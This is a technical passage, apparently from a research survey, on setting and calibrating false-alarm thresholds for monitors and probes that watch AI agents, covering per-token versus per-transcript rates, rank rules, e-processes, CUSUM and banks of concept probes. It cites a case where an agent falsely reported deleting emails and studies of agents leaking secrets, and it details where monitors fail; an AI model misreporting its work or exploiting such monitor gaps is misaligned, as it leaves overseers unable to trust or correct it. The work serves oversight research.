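The AUROC of 0.92 is measured per attempt, whereas the recall of zero is measured over 38 cases. Gao reports both figures in the abstract but leaves this monitor out of a chart of AUROC against recall because pairing them would mix units. The paper doesn't give the monitor's AUROC per case. The result is a clear reason not to predict recall per case from AUROC per attempt, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the change of unit and how much from a few harmless attempts with high scores.

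The other monitors raised too many false alarms at the 10% setting. A probe on the last token raised them in 14 of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt (18.7%), and the text-based and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token probe would have had only a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The test cases evidently differed from those used to set the threshold, and choosing the right unit does not prevent that.

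An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate in one group of cases. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in two cases, both involving the messaging app Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the Slack cases, although a rate based on two alarms is very uncertain.

Gao also recalculated the results with fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor detected 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five and 2 of 38 with ten. A decline is expected because more attempts push up the threshold, but the first attempt also happened to give an unusually good result. Only four of the ten attempts had enough harmless cases to set a threshold on their own, and recall on these ranged from 5% to 36%, with the first attempt the highest. At the 10% setting, recall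 showed no steady decline.

The ten-attempt unit suits a system that retries tasks, and Gao describes it as a stress test. It doesn't estimate the false-alarm rate of an agent that runs once or of a system that stops at the first alarm. Many attempts never reached the point where the monitor reads the model, so the 82 cases averaged about seven scored attempts each. The test covered one 7B agent model and one kind of attack, and it had 38 positive cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao set in advance. With 38 cases, detecting none would be consistent with a true recall of up to about 9%.

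### Recall per trajectory, false alarms per turn

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect agents that mislead their users. They gave agents everyday tasks, such as managing email and shopping, under pressure from broken files, query limits or conflicting orders. In one run, an agent used up its query quota without deleting any email, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of that agent's actions and labeled false claims as falsification.

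Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on its activations. They scored each trajectory by the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote. On a test set of 37 Gemini trajectories with falsification and 295 without, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the trajectories with falsification when the threshold was set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

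The detection rate is measured per trajectory, but the false-alarm rate is measured per harmless turn. A positive trajectory has many chances to be detected, because it counts if any of its turns crosses the threshold. The table estimates what the false-alarm rate per trajectory would be if turns were independent. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns, and the longest has 60.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Recall per trajectory | Estimated false alarms per trajectory, 16 turns | Estimated false alarms per trajectory, 60 turns |
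|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% | 45% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% | 70% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% | 95% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, a monitor that produced random scores would flag 15% of 16-turn trajectories, whether positive or harmless. That is close to the falsification probe's 18.9% detection rate on positive trajectories. A reader who mistook the 1% for a rate per trajectory would think the random monitor did 15 times better than chance.

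The AUROC suggests that the probe is much better than that, and it also limits the false-alarm rate per trajectory, provided that Zhang and colleagues computed it from the same trajectory scores. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of positive trajectories score below the threshold. Let $f$ be the share of harmless trajectories that score above it. Each of those harmless trajectories outranks each of the missed positives, so at least $0.432f$ of all pairs are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 leaves room for only 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order, which gives

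$$f \le \frac{0.021}{0.432} \approx 4.9\%$$

This is far below the 28% that independence predicts. False alarms may cluster in a few trajectories, or the neutral turns may come from other text that sets off the probe more often. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they chose those turns. At the 5% setting the probe missed no positive trajectories, so the argument gives no upper limit there, and the 100% recall is hard to interpret. Counting how many of the 295 harmless trajectories crossed each threshold would give the false-alarm rate per trajectory directly.

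The recall figures would be imprecise even if the units matched. With 37 positive trajectories, a measured recall of 56.8% is compatible with a true recall of about 41% to 71%. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the labels and also wrote some of the synthetic training dialogues, so the probe may partly have learned that model's criteria for deception.

### The same alarms counted both ways

Raghav reports rates per call and per episode for the same monitors, which lets us measure the mismatch. In the experiments, one agent holds a secret it must not share, such as a password-like token, and another agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds. The first agent sometimes reveals it. A probe on Qwen3-32B reads the last prompt token before each reply to predict whether that reply will leak the secret.

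The table compares the probe with Jev, a commercial language model that reads the transcript and estimates the probability of a leak. The harmless episodes are those in which the agent refuses throughout.

| Monitor | Leaking calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Leaking episodes flagged | Harmless episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 82% | 5.5% | 87% | 59% |
| Jev | 26% | 4.8% | 74% | 61% |
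| Probe, stricter threshold | 21% | 0.1% | 26% | 4% |

At the first threshold, the probe flags 77 of 1,407 harmless calls, and those flags fall in 30 of the 51 harmless episodes (59%). The median harmless episode has 23 calls. If flags were independent and occurred at the intended rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes would have at least one, so clustering lowers the rate per episode only modestly.

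Jev flags 74% of the episodes in which the agent leaks, but also 61% of the harmless ones, so an alarm is only weak evidence that the agent will leak. Reporting that 74% beside its false-alarm rate of 4.8% per call would be misleading, because the two rates use different units. Most of its detections are early flags on calls that didn't leak, since it flags only 26% of the calls that did.

Such early flags also change the probe's precision. Of the 129 calls it flagged in episodes where the other agent asked for the secret, 31 leaked it, a precision of 24%. Another 21 came before the leak in episodes that did leak, and these count as false alarms when scoring per call but as correct warnings when scoring per episode. Per-episode precision is therefore higher, at 33 out of 63, or 52%.

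If an alarm stops the agent, the operator needs the false-alarm rate per episode. Reducing that rate to about one harmless episode in 25 cuts the leaking episodes the probe catches from 33 to 10 out of 38. Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off, so recall could be lower at a threshold fixed in advance. The six scenarios also share one template and don't cover the variety of harmless work that a deployed agent does.

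### Where the reviewer should look

An operator can count alarms by task and still record where each one came from. Without the location, a reviewer who learns that something in a 60-turn transcript looked suspicious may have to read all of it. With maximum pooling, the monitor can save the position of the highest score and show the reviewer that passage. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a run failed at step 20, and their monitor raised its first alarm at step 13. An operator counting by task could record this as one alarm, located at step 13.

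A monitor's ability to locate the faulty step needs its own test. If faulty steps usually come last, a monitor can do well by always picking the last step without reading the transcript. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore credits a method only if it beats the best of three fixed guesses (the first, middle and last steps).

A monitor can do well by both measures. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a language model told to check every step raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Among the faults it detected, it also named the right step for all 209 in which the agent had done something wrong. It did worse when the agent had stopped too early, and in 34 of those verdicts it pointed to a step that didn't exist, because the fault was an action the agent never took.

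Even when an alarm correctly locates a failure, the cause may lie in an earlier step. The annotation guide for *OpenClawBench* (2026) notes that an agent may commit to an unsupported assumption several steps before a tool failure reveals it. A reviewer who sees only the highest-scoring passage would miss that cause, so the alarm should include some of the preceding steps.

Judging each step separately doesn't necessarily help. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared monitors that judged a reasoning trace one step at a time, without seeing later steps, with monitors that read the whole trace. The step-by-step monitors named exactly the right step 19.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the whole-trace monitors, and missed more errors. The two groups differed in several ways besides the number of decisions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of judging each step separately.

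*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) scores each run by whether and when the monitor stops it. Stopping a successful run at any point is a false alarm. Stopping a failed run counts as a detection only at or after the step annotated as the decisive error, so a lucky early alarm gets no credit.

The objection is stronger when agents run for days. Nearly every task may then contain at least one false alarm, and a rate per task can't distinguish one false alarm from fifty. Operators of such agents also need the number of alarms per hour or per thousand steps. The same applies when each alarm sends a single step to a reviewer, because, as Raghav notes, the rate per call then measures the workload. In the harmless episodes from those experiments, a reviewer would have 77 items to check if each flagged call were handled separately, but 30 if each flagged episode were opened once.

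## Setting a threshold for a whole transcript

A false-alarm rate per token doesn't determine the rate per transcript, so the direct remedy is to set the threshold on whole-transcript scores.

### One score per harmless transcript

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model, the probe, the pooling rule and the unit on which an alarm counts.
2. Collect a calibration set: harmless transcripts that played no part in training the probe and that come from the kind of work the monitor will see.
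3. Run the complete monitor on each transcript and keep one number, such as the highest token score. If the unit is a task with several attempts, keep one number for the whole task.
4. Sort these numbers and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to stop agents that are heading for a wrong answer. The operator can directly estimate the any-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts whose highest score is above the threshold.

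An operator can set the threshold by sorting the highest scores from calibration transcripts, without modeling the correlation between tokens. In the earlier example, where noise came in runs of ten identical values, the right threshold for 200 tokens fell from 3.89 to 3.29. Sorting the highest scores of such transcripts would give a threshold near 3.29 even if the operator didn't know about the runs. The method also accounts for striking words, drifting activations and long stretches of server logs, as long as the calibration transcripts contain them in the usual proportions.

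### How many transcripts it takes

A threshold meant to keep false alarms within a 5% budget needs a safety margin, whose size depends on the number of calibration transcripts. Without a margin, the threshold is the score that 5% of those transcripts exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true false-alarm rate was within the budget only about half the time. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation was no better.

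Suppose the operator has $m$ independent harmless transcripts and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. Let $\alpha$ be the budget and $c$ the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless transcripts exceed. The threshold is too low only if all $m$ scores fall below $c$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of a bad threshold is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping that chance to 5% requires

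$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

| False-alarm budget per transcript | Harmless transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer transcripts than this, even the highest score is not a safe threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure then returns an infinite threshold, which never raises an alarm. Gao had 23 harmless templates for the browser agent but needed 29 for a 10% budget, so Gao reported no threshold rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

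The minimum gives a valid threshold but a wasteful one. On average, a new harmless transcript exceeds the highest of 299 scores with probability 1/300, or 0.33%, so the operator uses only a third of the 1% budget. With more transcripts, the operator can set the threshold at the $r$th highest score, which is too low only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ scores exceed $c$. The rule is to take the largest $r$ for which

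$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j} \le 0.05$$

For a 1% budget, this gives:

| Harmless transcripts | Score used as threshold | Average true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% |

Leaving part of the false-alarm budget unused lowers recall. In the noise model with 20,000-token responses and maximum pooling, 1% of harmless responses exceed a threshold of 4.89, and 0.33% exceed 5.10. Raising the threshold from 4.89 to 5.10 reduces recall for a single token at 6 deviations from 87% to 82%.

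The 95% means that if many operators each collected their own calibration transcripts, at least 95% of them would end up within the budget. Schirmer and colleagues also test a weaker guarantee, conformal risk control, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over possible calibration sets. It needs only 99 transcripts for a 1% budget, with the threshold at the highest score. But the true rate then exceeds 1% with probability $0.99^{99}$, or 37%, and the operator can't tell whether that has happened. An operator can also split a total risk budget between the chance of an unlucky calibration set and ordinary false alarms. By Sadhuka and colleagues' bound, a 4% false-alarm budget at 99% confidence keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% and requires 113 transcripts.

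If many transcripts share the same score, as they may when a probe's output is rounded, the monitor should raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Gao shows that the bound still holds under this rule, though it becomes more conservative.

A mislabeled transcript can do more damage. When the highest of 299 scores sets the threshold, one harmful transcript mislabeled as harmless may raise the threshold enough that the probe misses every similar case. An operator should read the highest-scoring calibration transcripts and remove only those that really are harmful. Removing harmless ones because they look odd would make the threshold too low.

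### More tokens are not more transcripts

Fifty-nine transcripts of 10,000 tokens each contain 590,000 token scores but only 59 highest scores, one per transcript. Cutting the transcripts into pieces produces more highest scores, but pieces of the same transcript share a project, a user and a set of tools, so an operator who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

In the earlier example, 5% of coding projects involve security work, and every 1,000-token section from those projects has a 20% chance of a false alarm. If an operator collects 20 transcripts of 50 sections each, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that none of them involves security and the monitor raises no alarm in 1,000 sections. If the sections were independent, this result would show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.3% per section. But the true rates are 1% per section and about 5% per transcript.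 Longer transcripts wouldn't fix this, because 20 transcripts are too few to establish a 5% rate.

Repeated attempts at one task and hundreds of tasks from a single customer raise the same problem. New transcripts help only if they come from new projects, users and tasks.

### When the monitored work changes

The guarantee holds only if new transcripts come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new version of the model, a new tool or a different group of customers can invalidate it, and more calibration data from the old distribution doesn't restore it. On AgentDojo, Gao's thresholds passed the 10% test on 100 calibration cases but later produced nearly twice that rate.

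*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) measured a similar failure in a system that scores how strongly untrusted text influenced each argument of an agent's tool calls. A threshold set using attacks that copied the attacker's words verbatim was meant to keep an error rate at 2%. On attacks that didn't copy them, the error rate averaged 4.8% over six models and reached 60% in the worst case. Calibrating separately for each field of a tool call kept the rate within the 2% target.

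An operator therefore has to recalibrate the threshold after each change to the model or its tools, and monitor the alarm rate. If a threshold meant to flag 1% of transcripts starts flagging 3%, either harmful behavior has become more common or the harmless work has changed, and someone has to read the flagged transcripts to find out which.

### Short and long transcripts

With maximum pooling, a single threshold that meets a 1% budget overall still gives long transcripts a much higher false-alarm rate than short ones.

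Suppose 90% of harmless transcripts have 200 tokens and 10% have 20,000, and the scores are independent normal noise. A single threshold of 4.43 then produces 1% false alarms overall. It flags 0.1% of the short transcripts and 9.1% of the long ones, so long transcripts account for about 91% of all false alarms. The table compares this with a separate threshold for each length.

| | 200 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
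|---|---|---|
| False alarms, one threshold | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| False alarms, separate thresholds | 1% | 1% |
| Recall for 1 token at 6 deviations, one threshold | 94% | 95% |
| Recall for 1 token at 6 deviations, separate thresholds | 98% | 87% |
| Recall for 20 tokens at 2 deviations, one threshold | 14% | 22% |
| Recall for 20 tokens at 2 deviations, separate thresholds | 45% | 5% |

Separate thresholds raise recall on short transcripts and lower it on long ones, while the total number of false alarms stays the same. They catch more attacks if most attacks happen in short chats, but a single threshold catches more if the dangerous behavior occurs mainly in long agent runs. The single threshold also gives people who use the agent for long tasks more false alarms. Some of the apparent recall on long transcripts is luck, because the monitor flags 9% of the harmless ones.

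Each length band with its own threshold needs its own calibration set. Five bands with a 1% false-alarm limit in each require 299 harmless transcripts per band, or 1,495 in total, and the longest band is usually the hardest to fill. Within a wide band, the longest transcripts still cause most of the false alarms.

Alternatively, the threshold can rise smoothly with length. In the noise model it would be 3.89 at 200 tokens, 4.42 at 2,000 and 4.89 at 20,000. If a 2,000-token transcript shared a band with mostly 20,000-token ones, its threshold would be near 4.89 and recall for the single token would be 87%, compared with 94% under the rising threshold. The operator can fit the curve on one set of transcripts and use another set to find how far to shift it. The second set needs only 299 transcripts for a 1% false-alarm rate overall. But this doesn't guarantee the rate at any particular length,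 and if the curve has the wrong shape, some lengths will get more than their share of false alarms.

In a few applications, the threshold for each length can be calculated from theory. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) detects watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a language model leaves in its text. The detector adds up one score per token, and in unmarked text each score follows a known distribution with a mean of 1. The sum over $T$ tokens then follows a gamma distribution, which gives the exact threshold. For a 1% false alarm rate, it is about 234 at 200 tokens (1.17 per token) and 20,330 at 20,000 tokens (1.02 per token). The distribution is known because the watermark's designer controls the random numbers behind the scores. Probe scores on harmless text have no known distribution, so an operator has to estimate the thresholds from transcripts.

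### While the agent is still running

A monitor that can interrupt an agent needs no further correction if the operator set a single threshold using the highest score from each complete harmless transcript, because that calibration already included false alarms at any point in the run.

A threshold that depends on length is harder to apply, because nobody knows the final length in advance. An operator might use the rising curve's value at the length so far, comparing the 200th token's score with 3.89 and the 20,000th token's score with 4.89. Each threshold would give a 1% false alarm rate if it were applied to every token up to that point, but the earlier tokens were compared with lower thresholds. In the noise model, about 10% of harmless 20,000-token transcripts would therefore cross the curve somewhere.

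The operator can fix this by calibrating the whole curve at once. The operator subtracts the curve from the token scores, keeps the largest difference in each harmless transcript, and applies the rank rule to those differences to get a constant to add to the curve. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that the rank rule works for any score computed from the run so far, as long as the operator fixes the score's formula before looking at the transcripts used to set the threshold.

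Researchers in robotics use a similar construction called a conformal band. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, monitor robots for signs of failure and set thresholds that vary over time, because scores change between the phases of a successful run. They consider two kinds:

- A pointwise threshold allows a fixed share of successful runs to exceed it at each moment. At 5% per step, 92% of successful 50-step runs would raise an alarm if the steps were independent.
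- A functional band is a curve meant to stay above the entire score path of a new successful run with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Only the band limits false alarms per run. Its guarantee normally holds on average across calibration sets, as in conformal risk control, and not with 95% confidence for each set. Liu and colleagues also raise an alarm when either of two scores crosses its own threshold, and they calibrate the two independently, so the combined false-alarm rate could be up to twice the chosen level. Some of their thresholds depend on the fraction of the run completed. That suits a robot with a fixed routine, but with an agent it is seldom possible to tell how much of the task is left.

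### Spending a fixed budget

An operator without complete harmless runs can divide the budget among the individual tests. By the same upper bound as for token alarms, the chance of any false alarm is then at most the sum of the separate rates. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes*, use this to monitor financial data with windows of several sizes. If the operator plans $L_k$ tests with windows of size $k$ and assigns that size a share $\omega_k$ of the budget, each test gets

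$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha\,\omega_k}{L_k}$$

A 20,000-token run contains 1,000 non-overlapping windows of 20 tokens and 100 of 200 tokens. If a 1% false-alarm budget is split equally between the two window sizes, each 20-token test gets a false-alarm rate of 0.0005% and each 200-token test gets 0.005%. This guarantees that at most 1% of harmless runs raise any alarm within the planned 20,000 tokens. The guarantee holds only for the tests counted here, so a monitor that moves its windows one token at a time has to divide the budget among many more tests.

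This method gives up the main advantage of whole-transcript scores. It allows for the worst possible dependence, so thresholds are higher than necessary when neighboring scores overlap. The tiny per-window rates are also hard to verify. Confirming a rate of 0.0005% with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 independent harmless windows, while confirming the 1% budget takes only 299 complete transcripts. Çadırcı and Singull avoid this problem by simulating normally distributed data, but it would be risky to assume that probe scores are normally distributed.

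If the run has no planned end, the operator can give test number $t$ a share $1/(t(t+1))$ of the budget. The shares of all the tests in an endless run add up to one, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within the budget. The first test gets half the budget and the thousandth gets about a millionth, so harm that starts late needs much stronger evidence to trigger an alarm.

### Evidence that adds up

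The monitors described so far compare each score with a threshold separately. An e-process instead accumulates evidence over the run. It starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by the score's probability in a harmful run divided by its probability in a harmless run.

Suppose each step's score is either high or low, and that it is high 40% of the time in harmful runs and 10% of the time in harmless ones. A high score multiplies the total by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. In a harmless run the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of a harmless run's total ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the run is. For a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the threshold is 100, and a run with five high and five low scores would pass it with a total of about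 135.

The guarantee needs no calibration data, but the probabilities must be correct given everything earlier in the run. Treating neighboring token scores as independent violates this condition. Ten identical high scores in a row on harmless text would multiply the total by $4^{10}$, about a million. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore train a classifier at each step to estimate the ratio from all the scores so far. Because these estimates can be wrong, the researchers replace the $1/\alpha$ threshold with one set by applying the rank rule to the highest total from each successful run in a separate calibration set.

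Sadhuka and colleagues report that, across six datasets, this caught more failing runs than a threshold on the raw scores, and caught them earlier. Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit. In their tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model worked through mathematics problems step by step, and a separate model scored each step. A single calibrated threshold kept false alarms within the budget and detected about as many wrong solutions as the version of *E-valuator* that uses the rank rule. The version that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its budget on the Mistral solutions at the 5% and 10% settings, as one would expect if the estimated ratios were inaccurate.

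The single threshold also flagged wrong solutions earlier, after about half of their steps. But the delay is averaged only over the solutions each monitor detected, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will seem slower. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the rank-rule version of *E-valuator* detected the most. None of the budgets was below 5%, so the study doesn't show which method is better at 1%.

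The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model with the Mistral model's own token probabilities, detection at a budget of about 30% fell from above 90% to around 50%.

### Cumulative sums and the time between alarms

An e-process is slow to detect harm that begins late. After 100 typical harmless steps in the example, with ten high scores and 90 low ones, the total has shrunk to about one seven-billionth. Harmful behavior then multiplies the total by a typical factor of 1.37 per step, so the total takes about 88 more steps to reach 100.

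A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, solves this by never starting a step from below 1. If $L_n$ is the ratio at step $n$, the total is

$$M_n = L_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1}, 1)$$

The name comes from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. Harmless history can no longer count against later evidence. But because the detector starts afresh so many times, it will normally raise a false alarm eventually if a harmless run goes on long enough, so it needs a different kind of guarantee.

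Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that an e-detector with threshold $b$ takes at least $b$ steps on average to raise its first false alarm. An e-detector is a running total whose expected value in harmless data, under any stopping rule, is at most the expected number of steps. The total is at least $b$ when the alarm goes off, so the expected number of steps must be at least $b$. CUSUM is an e-detector, and so is the Shiryaev–Roberts detector, which replaces $\max(M_{n-1},1)$ with $M_{n-1}+1$. With the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts raises an alarm at least as early as CUSUM, and Shin and colleagues recommend it when there is no harmless data for finding a lower threshold for CUSUM.

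Even when the average wait for a false alarm is long, many tasks can have one early. A monitor that raised a false alarm at the first step half the time and otherwise waited 2,000 steps would average about 1,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors can't behave like this, because their chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ steps is at most $t/b$. For tasks of varying length, the overall false-alarm rate is at most the average length divided by $b$.

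To hold false alarms to 1% on 200-step tasks, an e-detector therefore needs a threshold of 20,000. In the example, if harm begins at step 101, the e-detector takes about 32 more steps to detect it, compared with 88 for the e-process. If harm begins at the first step, the e-detector still takes about 32 steps, but the e-process takes only about 15. With the same threshold, the e-detector's bound on false alarms grows with the length of the task, reaching 10% at 2,000 steps. The e-detector is therefore better suited to agents that run for days, where operators limit alarms per hour, than to guaranteeing a false-alarm rate for each task.

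Shin and colleagues note that an e-detector can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the initial weights of the fresh starts add up to no more than 1. Late starts then have small weights, so the later harm begins, the longer the delay in detecting it.

All these results require a ratio whose expected value in harmless text, given all the preceding text, is at most 1. Recent detectors for language models don't meet this condition. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) detects when models get stuck in repetition. It reports that false alarms have to be calibrated and reported from measurements because the detector resets and its score depends on earlier text. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares each 64-token window with reference windows from similar positions.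 This roughly corrects for drift, but each window overlaps the next by half, so the formal guarantees still don't apply.

An operator can still use a cumulative sum to detect harm that starts late by treating the sum as another pooling rule. The operator computes it on every harmless calibration transcript, keeps the highest value from each, and sets the threshold with the rank rule. With 299 transcripts, this limits the false-alarm rate to 1% per transcript with 95% confidence, even if the ratios in the sum are wrong.

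## Running many concept probes on the same response

A threshold set on whole transcripts limits the false alarms from a single probe. An operator watching for deception, threats, political persuasion and many other concepts has to run a probe for each, and each probe adds its own false alarms. If 200 independent probes each flag 1% of harmless responses, a harmless response has an 87% chance of being flagged by at least one.

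Operators have little computational reason to keep a probe bank small. Based on McKenzie and colleagues' figures, 200 mean probes would add about 0.001% to Llama-3.3-70B's computation per token.

### Where the concepts come from

The simplest detector in a bank is a concept vector. A researcher averages the activations from texts that contain the concept, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first:

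$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The token score is the product $v \cdot h_t$. Researchers also add such vectors to a model's activations to steer its behavior. Sadeghi and Becker found that, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the direction that steered best was never the one that detected best, so a bank built from existing steering vectors may not contain the best probes.

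Sparse autoencoders supply concepts without labeled texts. Each is a network trained to rebuild every activation from a few features in a dictionary of thousands. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) argue that these networks take a lot of compute to train and may lack the concept that a policy needs.

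The researchers chose 23 concepts themselves and trained one small classifier to detect them all. The concepts include instructions to the user (click a link, send money), behaviors (making threats, posing as a human) and topics (taxation, electoral politics). For each concept, they had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts. They told the monitored model to think about the concept while revising each text, and trained the classifier on the activations from the revision. The classifier outputs a separate probability for each concept and adds less than 1% to the monitored model's generation time.

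*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, uses 500 concepts and scores each by its highest token score. It evaluates each concept separately, which measures how well a detector finds its own concept. An operator running all 500 detectors would also need to know how often at least one gives a false alarm on a response that contains none of the concepts. If the detectors were independent and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, this would happen in 99.3% of such responses.

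### The effective number of probes

The any-alarm formula for tokens also works for independent probes, with the number of probes $K$ in place of the number of tokens. If each probe flags 1% of harmless responses, the formula gives:

| Probes | Average false alarms per harmless response | Harmless responses with any alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |
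| 500 | 5 | 99% |

Probes for related concepts overlap. A rude message may trigger the detectors for threats, hostility and coercion together, so false alarms pile up on fewer responses. Suppose an operator runs the 200 probes on harmless traffic and finds that 40% of responses raise an alarm. The effective number of tests is then

$$m = \frac{\ln(1-0.40)}{\ln(1-0.01)} \approx 51$$

The bank flags as many responses as 51 independent probes would. The total number of alarms is the same as it would be if all the bank's probes were independent, so each flagged response has five alarms on average instead of 2.3.

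The effective number can't be calculated from the per-probe rates alone. Gao's bounds for repeated tests apply here too, and for 200 probes at 1% they allow any rate from 1% to 100%. The operator has to measure it:

1. Set each probe's threshold on one collection of harmless responses.
2. Run the whole bank on a second collection, with no more than one response per conversation, and record which probes fire on each response.
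3. Compute each probe's false-alarm rate $p_j$ and the share $R$ of responses on which any probe fires.

In practice the rates $p_j$ differ from probe to probe. The effective number is then

$$m = K \cdot \frac{\ln(1-R)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln(1-p_j)}$$

With 1,000 responses, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate of about 37% to 43%. If the average per-probe rate is 1%, the effective number lies between 46 and 56. This estimate is precise enough for planning, but it applies only to that bank, at those thresholds, on that kind of traffic. An operator who moves the bank from customer service to coding agents has to measure it again.

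The same record shows which probes add most to the any-alarm rate. If the probes for threats and coercion always flag the same harmless responses, removing one of them does not change the rate. If a probe is the only one to flag 1% of harmless responses, removing it lowers the rate by one percentage point. For each probe, the operator can compare the number of harmless responses that only that probe flags with the number of harmful responses that only it catches.

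Detectors often overlap in the one bank for which there are figures, but the figures are ambiguous. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that 54% of dialogues contained a token on which several concepts were active at once. In the main text they describe this as a share of the malicious dialogues they detected, but in the appendix they describe it as a share of all the conversations in the evaluation. Most of the evaluation conversations were harmless, so if the appendix is right, at least 40% of the harmless ones had such a token.

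### Twelve channels and two calibration runs

A bank of probes can also fail because its thresholds are based on too little data. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for training runs rather than responses. It tracks several activation statistics, called channels, and raises an alarm if any of them shows signs that further training is damaging the model.

Wang simulated 12 independent channels and set each channel's threshold so that the channel raised no alarm on either of two harmless calibration series. On new harmless series, individual channels had false-alarm rates from 4% to 58%, and at least one channel raised a false alarm on 98.5% of the series.

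With two calibration series, the threshold for a channel is the higher of their two peaks. A new harmless series is equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest peak of the three, so even a single channel raises a false alarm one time in three on average because the calibration set is so small. Adding channels increases the overall rate. With 12 independent channels, the chance that none raises a false alarm is $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%, so the predicted overall false-alarm rate is 99.2%. Wang's simulation produced a rate close to this.

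| Threshold for each channel | 1 channel | 12 independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| Highest peak of 2 harmless series | 33% | 99% |
| Highest peak of 299 harmless series | 0.3% | 4% |
| True false-alarm rate of exactly 1% | 1% | 11% |

The shortage of calibration data raises the false-alarm rate more than the number of channels does. Cutting the 12 channels to one would lower the rate from 98.5% to 33%, whereas keeping all 12 with accurate 1% thresholds would lower it to 11%.

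Wang's real monitor had the same problem. It watched five statistics for both rises and falls, which makes ten tests, and was calibrated on two healthy training runs. Wang did this three times, holding out a different healthy run each time, and the monitor always raised a false alarm on the held-out run. One statistic averaged 814.2 in one healthy run and about 813 in the other two, but varied by only about 0.5 within a run. More measurements from the same two runs couldn't have shown how much a third would differ. When Wang measured changes from each run's own starting point, false alarms still occurred in two of the three cases.

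Probe banks have an advantage over this setting because harmless transcripts are much easier to collect than healthy training runs, and every transcript can help calibrate every probe. But the rank rule's 95% confidence applies to each threshold separately. If an operator uses the rule to set 200 thresholds, up to ten on average will be too low.

### Any probe, at least two, or all of them

An operator can reduce false alarms by changing what counts as an alarm. The most sensitive rule raises an alarm when any probe fires. Another common rule requires at least two probes to fire, but it still often raises false alarms in a large bank. With 200 independent probes, each with a 1% false alarm rate per response, two or more fire on 60% of harmless responses.

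Overlap removes even that benefit. Suppose the 200 probes form 50 groups of four, and the four probes in a group always fire together:

| Rule | Independent probes | Groups of four identical probes |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 200 fires | 87% | 39% |
| At least two of 200 fire | 60% | 39% |
| Two named probes both fire | 0.01% | 0.01% from different groups, 1% from the same group |

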